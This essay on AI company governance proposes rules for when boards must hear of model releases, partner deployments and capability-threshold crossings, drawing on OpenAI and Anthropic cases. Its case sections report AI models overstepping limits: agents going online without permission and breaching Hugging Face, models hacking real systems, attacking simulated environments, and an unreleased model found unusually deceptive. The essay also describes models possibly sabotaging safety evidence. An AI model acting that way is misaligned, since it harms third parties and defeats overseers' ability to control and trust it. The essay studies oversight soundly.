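> Management shall compare each release with the model as the last notice described it, not with the previous version. Releases of the same model within twelve months count together. An update is also major if, since the last notice about the model, six months have passed or the model's effective compute has grown fourfold. One notice may cover a plan with several stages, but management shall send another before departing from the plan.

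The catch-all is the reasonable-director standard, with two additions to deal with busy and optimistic managers:

> Management shall not rely on its own forecast of low use or misuse when deciding whether a reasonable director would consider any other release important. Any member of the safety review body may require a notice.

### Sorting eight hypothetical releases

| Hypothetical release | Item that applies | Result |
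|---|---|---|
| A fix for wrong dates in a chatbot's answers, one month after the last notice | None | No notice |
| A cheaper version of a model described to the board in the last notice, two months ago; the reviewing body has confirmed in writing that it needs no review | None | No notice |
| A free chat app built on an existing model, with low expected use | 2 | Notification |
| A new base model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, offered to 5,000 customers as a "research preview" | 1 | Notification |
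| An existing assistant that can now book and pay for travel without asking | 3 | Notification |
| A third small update in four months, after which refusals of dangerous requests have fallen from 98% to 92% | 4, under the aggregation rule | Consultation |
| An updated model that may have reached the threshold for cyberattacks, sold to 40 security companies | 5 | Consultation |
| A small coding model whose weights anyone can download | 6 | Approval |

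The cheaper model needs no notice only because someone obtained written confirmation. Without it, the same release would need a board vote under item 7. Going from no notice to a board vote is a large jump, but it gives managers a strong reason to ask the reviewers, who can answer an easy case in an afternoon.

A vote on the small coding model looks excessive if stronger models are already free to download. The board could give standing approval to release the weights of models below a certain level of capability. It should set that level itself, because managers who want to release a model are not the best judges of whether it is harmless.

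### Running the four OpenAI cases through the draft

The draft rule handles the four reported cases fairly well, but anyone writing a rule after the fact can make it fit them. The cases are more useful for finding gaps in the rule than for showing that it would work in a situation its drafters didn't anticipate.

ChatGPT falls under item 2 because it offered a general-purpose model to the public in a new product. Neither the age of GPT-3.5 nor the low forecast would matter. The outside directors would have received a notice, although they might well have let the launch go ahead without objecting.

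The GPT-4 test in India would have counted as a release, since the people using Bing had not agreed to test anything. Item 1 would probably apply as well, since the research group Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 operations, though OpenAI has not published the figure. Item 7 would apply because Microsoft lacked the joint panel's clearance. These provisions would help only if OpenAI's managers knew about the test in time, and it is unclear from the reports whether they did. The draft therefore needs a separate rule for partners to work in practice, even though its definitions cover the India case.

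The three GPT-4 features would also have come before the board, because two of them lacked the panel's approval. But Altman reportedly told the directors that the panel had approved all three, and defining a major release can't prevent someone from making a false statement. The written confirmation in item 7 helps if directors insist on seeing it, as Toner did when she asked for the documents.

Item 7 best fits the case of GPT-4 Turbo. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety panel. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", Futurism reports. The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Her account supports the version in which Altman made the claim to a colleague, though he may have repeated it to the board. Under item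 7, only the panel, not the lawyers, could have excused the model from review, and the release would have needed a vote without the panel's written confirmation.

### When a partner controls the launch

A company cannot give its directors advance notice of a launch that it doesn't know about. If the partner sets the date, the company has most influence when it signs the contract, before the partner has built anything on the model. A partner rule should therefore apply both at signing and at deployment:

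> Management shall notify every director before it signs or materially amends an agreement that lets another company or a government deploy the company's models. It shall consult the board if the company will be unable to monitor or suspend that use. Management shall notify the directors again before any deployment under the agreement that would be a major release if the company carried it out itself. If management learns of a deployment late, it shall tell the directors at once.

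The last sentence matters because a partner may break its promises. In the India case, this duty would have applied as soon as any OpenAI manager knew of the test.

The contract has to require the partner to provide the information this rule needs, starting with notice of the launch. The partner must give that notice earlier than the board is due to receive its own. If directors should have 14 days' notice and staff need a week to prepare it, the partner has to write at least 21 days ahead. For a launch on July 1, OpenAI's partner would write by June 10 and the directors would hear by June 17.

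"Deployment" needs a definition, or a partner can avoid the notice requirement by calling its launch an experiment. The definition should cover tests on live users, whether or not the users know about them. It should also cover a change of the model behind an existing product, as may have happened with Sydney.

The developer also needs a right to suspend a partner's deployment. If the partner reaches the model through the developer's servers, the developer can cut off access in minutes. If the partner holds a copy, the developer can only complain, sue or refuse to supply the next model. Partners will reasonably object that they cannot build a business on a product the developer may withdraw, so the right should be narrow. For example, it could apply only to deployments that began without notice or that pose a serious danger.

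Finally, someone has to pass the partner's notice to the directors, since an employee can complete a contract review like Anthropic's without the board seeing it. The simplest way is for the partner to send a copy to the secretary of the developer's board. If the partner worries about leaks because a director has ties to a competitor, the secretary can withhold commercial details from that director.

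A short clause can cover most of this:

> "Deployment" means any use of the model by people outside the partner's development team, including a test on live users and a change of the model behind an existing product. The partner shall give the developer 21 days' written notice of each deployment, with a copy to the secretary of the developer's board. The partner shall require the same notice from anyone it supplies with the model. The developer may suspend for up to 21 days any deployment that begins without notice, and may suspend at any time a deployment that poses a serious danger.

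### Microsoft and the cloud companies

OpenAI and Microsoft amended their partnership on April 27, 2026. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI's products will still "ship first" on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. The summary that OpenAI (2026) published contains nothing about safety review, notice of deployments or the right to suspend one. The full contract is not public and may well include such terms, so an outsider cannot tell whether Microsoft would have to warn OpenAI before repeating the India test.

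OpenAI and Microsoft have had several chances to add a notice clause. They have revised their partnership terms at least three times since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026).

OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud services (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*), so the same model may go live on different clouds on different days. index.vn's *OpenAI ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50 billion Amazon deal* notes that the announcement does not define "first", so nobody outside the companies knows whether Azure gets a lead of an hour or a month. The board's deadline should run from the earliest launch date on any cloud.

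Most cloud deals should not require a new notice. If directors already know about a model and a cloud company such as Amazon sells it to the same kinds of customers with the same safeguards, nothing important has changed. A new notice makes sense when the cloud company takes over monitoring, removes a filter, or offers the model to a group the earlier notice did not mention.

OpenAI's directors very probably knew of the April deal beforehand, since the board had voted on Microsoft's investment in 2023 and this contract was also worth billions. The published terms and the coverage do not report whether they did. But directors can approve a deal's financial terms without learning which models the partner will deploy, or when.

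### Military use

The disputes of early 2026 over military use concerned who controls a model after its developer has supplied it to others. In February, The Wall Street Journal reported that the US military had used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The military reportedly had access through Palantir, a data company that works with Anthropic. Anthropic would not comment on whether anyone had used Claude in a particular operation. In such arrangements, a developer may have a contract with one company while another organization decides how to use the model. The sample clause therefore extends the duty of notice to anyone the partner supplies.

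Later that month the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the department's classified networks. Altman said a few days later that the company should not have rushed, and OpenAI amended the agreement to strengthen the limits on domestic surveillance.

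There seem to be no public reports on whether either company told its outside directors in advance. The partner rule would have required consultation on OpenAI's agreement, because a developer can see little of what happens on a classified network. Two weeks of discussion might have delayed OpenAI's deal or even lost it. But Altman's regret suggests that a few days of questions from directors could have spared the company an embarrassing amendment.

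Military customers will resist parts of the sample clause. No commander wants a supplier to have the power to switch off software during an operation, and most directors lack the security clearance to be told about operations. A workable contract could require notice of new categories of use, such as a move from office work to choosing targets, but not of individual missions. The right to suspend could apply only to new uses, so that it never interrupts a use already under way.

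### Should directors be involved in products at all?

Many executives would object that product decisions are their job. Directors who meet a few times a year know less about the models than the staff do, and a company that waits for them will lose to competitors that don't. Involving the board closely also blurs responsibility, since a chief executive whose launch goes wrong can say that the board knew.

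The objection is strongest against approval, so the draft requires a vote only for releasing weights that the company can't recall and for departures from its own safety rules. The objection also applies to consultation, though less strongly. Directors who have a week to ask questions may start to bargain over features, and managers may concede to avoid conflict. A chair can limit this by keeping the discussion to risk. None of the seven items concerns price, design or marketing.

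This objection is much weaker against notification, which leaves the decision with management. Suppose a company makes 300 product changes a year and 15 of them are major. If each notice takes half an hour to read, a director spends seven and a half hours a year on them, which is a modest demand on someone who shares ultimate responsibility for the company.

Boards can also recruit people who understand the subject. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) describes the committee's role as "overseeing risk management" and says he hopes to contribute expertise. Overseeing risk is different from managing products, but it requires the committee to learn about the riskiest products before customers do.

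## Deciding when a capability jump must reach the board

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done badly on safety tests. The draft definition of a major release would not have required management to tell the directors about the model, since OpenAI never released it. But the company kept it and intends to build on it. Directors who are told only about releases would not learn of such a model, and they would learn late about the models that are released.

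### Why a release trigger comes too late

By launch day, a company's staff may have used a model for months to write code and run experiments. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI acknowledged that a model could take unauthorized harmful actions during internal development as well as after release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the Critical level, even if the company has no plans to release it.

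Anthropic expects sabotage by misaligned models to be a concern first inside large AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence staff use to judge their safety. If that happened, directors who first heard about a model at launch might be reading test results that an AI system had helped distort.

Tests can also do harm directly. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during a test. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that Anthropic and Meta have since said their own models hacked real systems before release.

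A board can therefore ask for notice before internal deployment too. OpenAI and Anthropic already check models at that point. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block internal use, and Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on the company's review before internal deployment. Sending the outcome to the directors would add very little work.

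The rule needs a limit, because researchers try out new versions all the time. Anthropic's Risk Reports single out internal models that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and a board could start by requiring notice of those. It could add models with access to the company's security systems or to other models' weights. A trial by ten researchers that lasts an afternoon would not require notice.

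Staff may discover a dangerous ability on the first day of testing, weeks before anyone proposes using the model for real work, so the rule also needs a trigger based on what the model can do.

### Four triggers for a capability jump

Capability thresholds are more definite triggers for board notice than "a big improvement", but the rule must also specify how sure staff must be that a model has crossed one. Management could notify the board when staff confirm a crossing, when they cannot rule one out, or when they forecast one. Dangerous behavior in a test can justify a notice regardless of the model's scores.

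| Trigger | Who decides | What starts the clock | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company confirms that a model has crossed a threshold | An executive, advised by the safety panel | Completed tests and expert review | It comes late, and the executive may want to launch |
| Staff cannot rule out a crossing | The head of safety testing | Early results too strong to dismiss | A company that tests little can rule out very little |
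| Staff forecast a crossing | A named team, on fixed dates | A written estimate above a set probability | Nobody can check the estimate at the time |
| A model behaves dangerously in testing | The staff on call, or an outside tester | An alert that staff cannot show to be false | Alerts are common, and staff judge them in a hurry |

Confirmation is the easiest trigger to defend. OpenAI, for example, had several kinds of evidence for its case that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both. Directors should want this kind of evidence before they vote on a release,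 but it took OpenAI most of August to collect.

If staff must notify the board whenever they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the burden of proof shifts to those who think it has not. The head of safety testing can make that judgment without waiting for an executive. Anthropic acted on this standard in May 2025, when it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. A board should also require some evidence of danger, such as a score above an alert threshold like Google DeepMind's. Otherwise staff would have to report every model they had only begun to test.

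A forecast gives the most warning. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in June 2025 the company described its preparations for models that were approaching the High threshold in biology but had not reached it. Forecasts need a time limit, since most people at these companies expect models to cross every threshold eventually. A workable rule might require notice when staff put the chance of a crossing within six months at 25% or more. Staff should make the estimate every quarter and before each large training run, so that nobody has to decide when to ask for one.

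OpenAI already has a rule for dangerous behavior that a board could adapt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The post does not include a step for telling directors. A board could add one by setting a notification deadline that starts running when the 30 minutes end.

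### The Hugging Face dates

The months before the Hugging Face incident show how long a warning can stay with the staff who first see it. Sabin's summary of OpenAI's technical report gives the following timeline. About a month before June 27, 2026, an internal team saw agents going online when they were not allowed to. On June 27, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Responders traced it to the company's own agents, but the on-call staff let the test continue. By July 21, OpenAI had publicly said that one of its models caused the breach. It published the technical report on August 26 and conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

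The first signs therefore appeared about eight weeks before OpenAI's public statement, and the June alert came more than three weeks before it. It is harder to say when the company understood the signs. On June 27 the responders knew which agents were responsible, but they did not think the matter serious enough to stop the test. That judgment may have been reasonable, since people who run security tests expect agents to attack things.

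Deciding whether to stop a test is separate from deciding whether to tell the board. On-call staff can reasonably keep a test running and still send the board a few lines about it. The rule should specify that continuing the test does not cancel the duty to notify.

Sabin gives no date on which anyone told OpenAI's directors. They could have read about the breach in the news by July 21. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) knew about the signs in May or June.

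### Astra, August to September 2026

OpenAI handled its next case better. On August 7, 2026, after tests over the previous few days had shown a large improvement, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Every earlier model had been at High or below (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*). OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, extended its monitoring and said it would ask government agencies to test the model.

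The announcement says OpenAI reached this conclusion "last night", which would be August 6, while the company's August 18 post gives the date as August 7. The one-day difference hardly matters here, but a rule with a deadline needs a single recorded time.

The August 18 post also reported a two-week pause in some training of the company's latest models, and said the largest planned training run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Helen Toner, the former director, called the pause a positive sign. On August 28 OpenAI restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra. On September 1 it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes the company's president, Greg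 Brockman, calling the model a "generational leap".

Given these dates, if OpenAI's directors had been notified only once a crossing was confirmed, they would have heard two days before the release and four days after the company restarted its largest run. A trigger for crossings that staff could not rule out would have given them about four weeks' notice. A forecast might have come earlier still. OpenAI had released its first model rated High for cybersecurity in February, so a team asked in the spring could reasonably have estimated at least a 25% chance of a Critical model within six months. But that judgment benefits from hindsight, and the same team might also have predicted several crossings that never happened.

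On September 28, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The company will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, so it still has a model that its own tests found unusually deceptive.

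Also on September 28, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the released GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's tests before the release had suggested the opposite. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The Institute's tests were different, and Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, so the two results may not conflict. Directors should hear about both, so a trigger for dangerous behavior should cover findings by outside testers, including those about models already on sale.

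### What is public about the directors' part

OpenAI's posts of August 7, August 18 and September 1 attribute each decision to "we", without naming the person who made it or mentioning the board or the SSC. Under the Preparedness Framework, executives make such decisions and the SSC oversees them. Jackson calls the cancellation of GPT-6.1 "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI acted without a government, and does not identify who inside the company decided.

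GPT-6 Astra was clearly a major release, so OpenAI's promise to brief the SSC on major releases should have covered it. The promise did not clearly extend to the August finding, the restart of the training run or the cancelled model. The committee may well have known about all of them. Its chair, Zico Kolter, had testified in May that its questions often delayed models, and it would be strange if nobody had consulted it about the most dangerous model the company had built. But outsiders can't tell from the announcements whether the committee knew, or whether the other directors heard before the public did.

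OpenAI could easily settle this, without revealing anything about the model, by adding one sentence to such announcements that gives the date it told the SSC.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Astra was a single model that staff could test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a threshold that can be met without any single dangerous model, because it concerns the pace of the company's research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is doing more of the research.

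For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would see without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must look likely to bring even faster progress. In the policy's example, better methods and more computing power together increase effective compute ninefold in a normal year. At double the pace, two such years of progress would fit into one, and effective compute would increase 81-fold (9 × 9).

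In August 2026 Anthropic judged that it had not met the threshold, though SiliconANGLE reports that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version of the company's August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the models of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated that the private report's figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

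A board told only of confirmed crossings would have heard nothing at 1.97, because the threshold is 2. Measurements of this kind are too imprecise to justify treating those two figures differently. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, covered the company's more recent progress. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing and staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analyzed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when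 the team included other companies' models.

Anthropic's filings for its planned share offering changed over the same two weeks. On October 26 the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 9 it published an assessment in which it concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

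In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) had already concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic was past the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Anthropic was right to count expected progress. By the time a test shows that research has sped up, the company has already done the research. Outside reviews take even longer. METR (2026), for example, published its review of Anthropic's February report in May. But a forecast's reliability depends on the reasons behind it. The November 10 filing does not name the future models, the size of the expected speed-up or its date, and Anthropic had METR redact most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. That is a fair reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but not from directors, who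 owe the company confidentiality.

It is unclear when Anthropic's board learned of the November determination. The safety policy gives the decision to "we" and does not require anyone to tell the directors when the company meets the threshold. They would receive the next Risk Report after management had approved it. Securities law may have led them to learn of the determination sooner. A majority of a company's directors must sign the registration statement for a public offering, and they can be liable for serious errors in it. Companies often have one person sign amendments on the directors' behalf, so a signature doesn't prove that each of them read the new paragraph. Still, Anthropic's directors had a strong personal reason to ask about the determination, which they would not have had if the company had stayed private.

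### The disputed letter of 2023

Staff may also tell directors directly about a capability jump before anyone has measured it. Reuters reported on November 22, 2023, that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before it dismissed Sam Altman, warning of a discovery they said could threaten humanity. Two unnamed people described the letter as one of several factors behind the dismissal. Reuters connected it to a project called Q*, which could reportedly solve some mathematics problems at the level of grade-school students. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the researchers who wrote it did not respond to questions.

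The same day, The Verge cited a source, also unnamed, who said the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the dismissal. WilmerHale and Toner both later attributed the dismissal to problems between Altman and the board. Their explanations fit The Verge's account better, but the board could still have received a letter that made little difference. Q* seems to have been real, since Altman later called the reports about it an "unfortunate leak".

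If the letter existed, it contained a forecast, because a program that does grade-school mathematics is harmless and could worry researchers only because of what they expected to come next. On October 26, 2023, OpenAI had announced a Preparedness team whose job included forecasting catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. But the company did not publish its Preparedness Framework until December, so researchers had no published threshold to compare the discovery with. If the board had received regular forecasts, researchers who saw a surprising result in October could have had it included in the next one. The company secretary would also have had a record of what the directors received, so nobody would need to weigh one anonymous source against another.

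### The cost of false alarms

Early triggers cause more false alarms than late ones. Suppose a company tests 40 model versions in a year, and 4 of them cross a capability threshold. A sensitive trigger, which goes off whenever staff cannot rule out a crossing, might catch 90% of the real crossings but also go off for 20% of the 36 other versions. A strict trigger, which requires something closer to confirmation, might catch only 60% of the real crossings in time but go off for just 5% of the other versions.

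The sensitive trigger catches 3.6 crossings a year on average (90% of 4) and produces 7.2 false alarms (20% of 36), so the board gets about 11 notices, a third of which are correct. The strict trigger catches 2.4 crossings and produces 1.8 false alarms, for about 4 notices.

| Yearly average (hypothetical) | Sensitive trigger | Strict trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings caught | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Crossings missed | 0.4 | 1.6 |
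| False alarms | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Notices sent | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Share of notices that are right | 33% | 57% |
| Chance of missing at least one crossing | 34% | 87% |

The last row assumes that the misses are independent. In practice, versions of the same model resemble each other, so a weak test may miss several at once.

The sensitive trigger sends 6.6 more notices a year. If each takes half an hour to read and the board has nine members, the directors spend about 30 more hours a year in total, or 25 hours for each additional crossing caught. Most boards would accept that much extra reading to learn of a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

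The greater danger is that directors stop reading carefully when two in three notices are wrong. If they miss a third of the genuine warnings, they learn of only 2.4 crossings under the sensitive trigger, the same number as under the strict trigger if they read all of its notices carefully. Rarer crossings make this worse. If one version in 40 crossed a threshold, the sensitive trigger would send nearly nine notices a year, and about 10% would be right.

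Pausing work on a model is far more disruptive than reading a notice. OpenAI said that its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays" to its research. If every notice stopped work on the model for two weeks, the 7.2 false alarms would halt it for more than 14 weeks a year, and managers would soon look for reasons not to send any. A sensitive trigger should therefore require only notification. The decision to pause is separate, and staff can demand stronger evidence for it or, as in OpenAI's 30-minute rule, pause quickly and resume once they know more.

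A board could also have early warnings go only to its safety committee and confirmed crossings go to every director. A committee of four would spend about 22 hours a year on the 10.8 notices, compared with about 49 for the full board of nine. The other directors would then depend on the committee to pass on anything urgent, which is tolerable if any committee member can forward a warning without asking management.

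These error rates are invented, and no developer seems to have published real ones. OpenAI's suspicion about Astra and the alert of June 27 both turned out to be justified, but companies rarely announce their false alarms. A board should have staff record how each warning turned out, and use those records to raise or lower the trigger after a year. Anthropic's policy suggests that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure and carry lighter requirements, and a notice to directors is about the lightest requirement possible.

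### A draft trigger for unreleased models

The following clause would sit beside the definition of a major release. Its numbers are again starting points.

> Management shall notify every director, whether or not it plans a release, when (1) test results suggest that a model may have crossed a capability threshold and the head of safety testing cannot rule it out; (2) the safety team estimates at least a 25% chance that the company will cross a capability threshold within six months; (3) a model enters a real system without permission, or staff cannot promptly show that a serious safety alert is false; (4) the company is about to let a new model do large-scale research unattended, or give it access to security systems or model weights; or (5) the company cancels or postpones a release for safety reasons. The notice period starts with the first written record of the event, not with management's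 agreement that it occurred. Management shall notify the directors again when it confirms or rejects a suspected crossing.

The forecast in item 2 refers to the company rather than a model so that it also covers a threshold like Anthropic's. After the first notice about a forecast, the team needs to report only substantial changes, to avoid repetition. Item 3 could produce several notices in a month. Constantin counted at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks. One notice could cover related incidents, as long as the team sent it without waiting for the last of them.

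The rule on when the deadline starts running avoids the weakness in Form 8-K, whose deadline for reporting cyberattacks starts running only when the company decides that an incident is material. With Astra, OpenAI took more than three weeks to go from suspicion to confirmation, even though it was working quickly and in public.

Item 5 is the easiest to apply because a company always knows when it has cancelled a launch. The item would have covered GPT-6.1 Astra even if OpenAI's staff had disagreed about how dangerous the model was.

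## Timing, content and effect of the notice

The rule must specify who writes to the directors once a trigger is met, how early, and with what documents. It must also specify what the directors can do in response and what happens if they do nothing.

### Who sends it and who receives it

The OpenAI cases show the risk of relying on one person for news of safety reviews, so a rule that splits the work is safer than one that leaves the notice to the chief executive, the obvious sender. Under this rule, the head of safety testing writes the parts about tests and safeguards, and the executive in charge of the product describes the release. The company secretary, who keeps the board's records, sends the notice and logs the time. The chief executive can add comments but cannot hold the notice back. Since the secretary also works for management, the head of safety testing should be free to write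 to the directors directly if the notice has not gone out within a day.

Every director should receive the notice. A safety committee is better placed to read a long test report and question the staff who wrote it, but only a majority of the board can overrule or replace the chief executive. The rule can therefore require that all directors get the same notice and that the committee also read the documents and reply in writing. Sending the notice to more people increases the risk of a leak, though directors already handle merger plans and unpublished accounts.

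A company with several boards has to name one to receive the notice. It should name the board that can dismiss the chief executive, and also notify the safety committee if that belongs to another board. At OpenAI, this would mean notifying Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, separately.

### How much time testers and reviewers get

If the board is notified when management picks a launch date, directors can still change almost anything, but they have no test results to go on. Waiting for the last result gives them the best evidence they will get, but by then customers, partners and the marketing department expect a launch within days.

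OpenAI's leaders had set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, a model that handled text, speech and images, and the safety team squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week, according to a Washington Post article carried by the Sun Journal. OpenAI invited employees to the launch party before testing had begun. A member of the testing team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the staff had agreed afterward, "Let's not do it again." A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

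In April, the team's representative and company leaders, including Mira Murati, agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks so that it could start testing as soon as it had the model. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyze the results.

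Weeks before the launch, managers knew roughly when it would happen, what they would do if the tests went badly, and that the reviewers would be rushed. They could have told the directors all of this in half a page. A rule that required complete results would have given the directors nothing until the end of the testing week, probably only days before the launch.

Some testers had even less time in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version. OpenAI's own staff had most of August to test Astra. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025, but Apollo and METR do different work, so the figures don't establish a trend.

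An executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give federal agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The draft had asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that developers consider whether their release schedules should allow for this. The details are still unclear. The White House finalized the testing framework in August but had not published it when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reviewed it for Lawfare in mid-October. Still, a company that can give officials a model 30 days before launch can also tell its directors about it by then.

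Outsiders sometimes learn of a launch early. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) confirms that the company showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the June launch. Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026) mentions that in September OpenAI gave reporters launch materials for Astra in advance. OpenAI's directors may well have known before either group. A rule can ensure this by requiring that directors learn the launch date before anyone outside the company, except people testing the model.

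### Two notices instead of one

Sending two notices resolves most of the conflict between warning the board early and giving it good evidence. The first notice goes out at least 30 days before the release and contains no results. It gives the planned date and users, the tests staff intend to run, when they expect results, and the fallback if the results are bad. The second notice is complete, with the results and documents, and goes out at least 14 days before the release.

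Only new base models and releases that require consultation or approval need both the first notice and the complete notice. A new product built on a model the directors already know needs only the complete notice. For a partner deployment, the notice that directors receive before the company signs the contract replaces the first notice, since a partner may give only 21 days' warning of its launch.

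If OpenAI had sent a complete notice about Astra on September 1, when it confirmed the Critical finding, a fourteen-day notice period would have delayed the launch from September 3 to September 15. Managers racing a competitor would resist such a delay, with some reason. The rule can let the safety committee, which has to read the documents, shorten the period to as little as three days, provided its members record that they have read them. Astra could then have launched on September 4.

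Warnings about unreleased models need a separate deadline because there may be no launch date to count back from. Two days is enough time to write a few lines about a suspected threshold crossing. If a model has entered a real system without permission, Boeing's 24-hour standard for safety incidents is more suitable.

In a hypothetical case, a company is testing a model that may have reached the company's threshold for cyberattack capability, so the draft rule requires consultation before release.

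| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| February 1 | The head of safety testing cannot rule out a crossing and records this, which starts the two-day clock |
| February 3 | The secretary sends every director a five-line warning |
| February 12 | Management sets a launch date of March 30 and sends the first notice, 46 days ahead |
| February 22 | Outside testers receive a near-final version |
| March 12 | Most tests end and confirm the crossing; one outside tester needs until April 1 |
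| March 16 | The complete notice goes out, 14 days ahead |
| March 22 | Directors question the staff on a call |
| March 24 | Management decides to go ahead |
| March 25 | Engineers loosen a filter that was blocking legitimate work, and management sends a correction |
| March 26 | Two directors ask for a delay until the last tester has reported |
| April 1 | The tester reports no new problem, the directors withdraw their request, and the model launches |

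The directors first hear of the model 57 days before its release, and the procedure delays the launch by two days. If management had waited for the test results before notifying the board, the directors would not have heard until March 16. This timetable assumes that the tests finish on schedule. If they finished a week late, the complete notice would go out on March 23 and the launch would move to April 6, unless the committee shortened the wait.

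### What the notice contains

A complete notice has six parts. Managers can fill in all six and still tell the directors nothing useful, so the table compares a weak entry with a useful one for each part, using the same hypothetical model.

| Part | Weak entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| The release and its users | "Our next flagship model" | 40 security companies from March 30, all paying customers from May 4; the model can run software unattended |
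| Test results and gaps | "Testing is complete" | It broke into 6 of 20 protected systems, against 1 for the last model; nobody has tried it with customers' own tools |
| Safeguards | "Industry-leading protections" | The filter stopped 97 of 100 test attacks; one customer wants it switched off |
| Dissent among staff | "The team supports the launch" | Two of eleven reviewers wanted another month; their memo is attached |
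| Approvals | "Cleared by the safety panel" | The panel's signed decision of March 15, with one condition that engineers have not yet met |
| What would make management stop | "We will monitor closely" | Management will suspend access if the filter stops fewer than 95 of 100 test attacks, or if a customer uses the model in a real attack |

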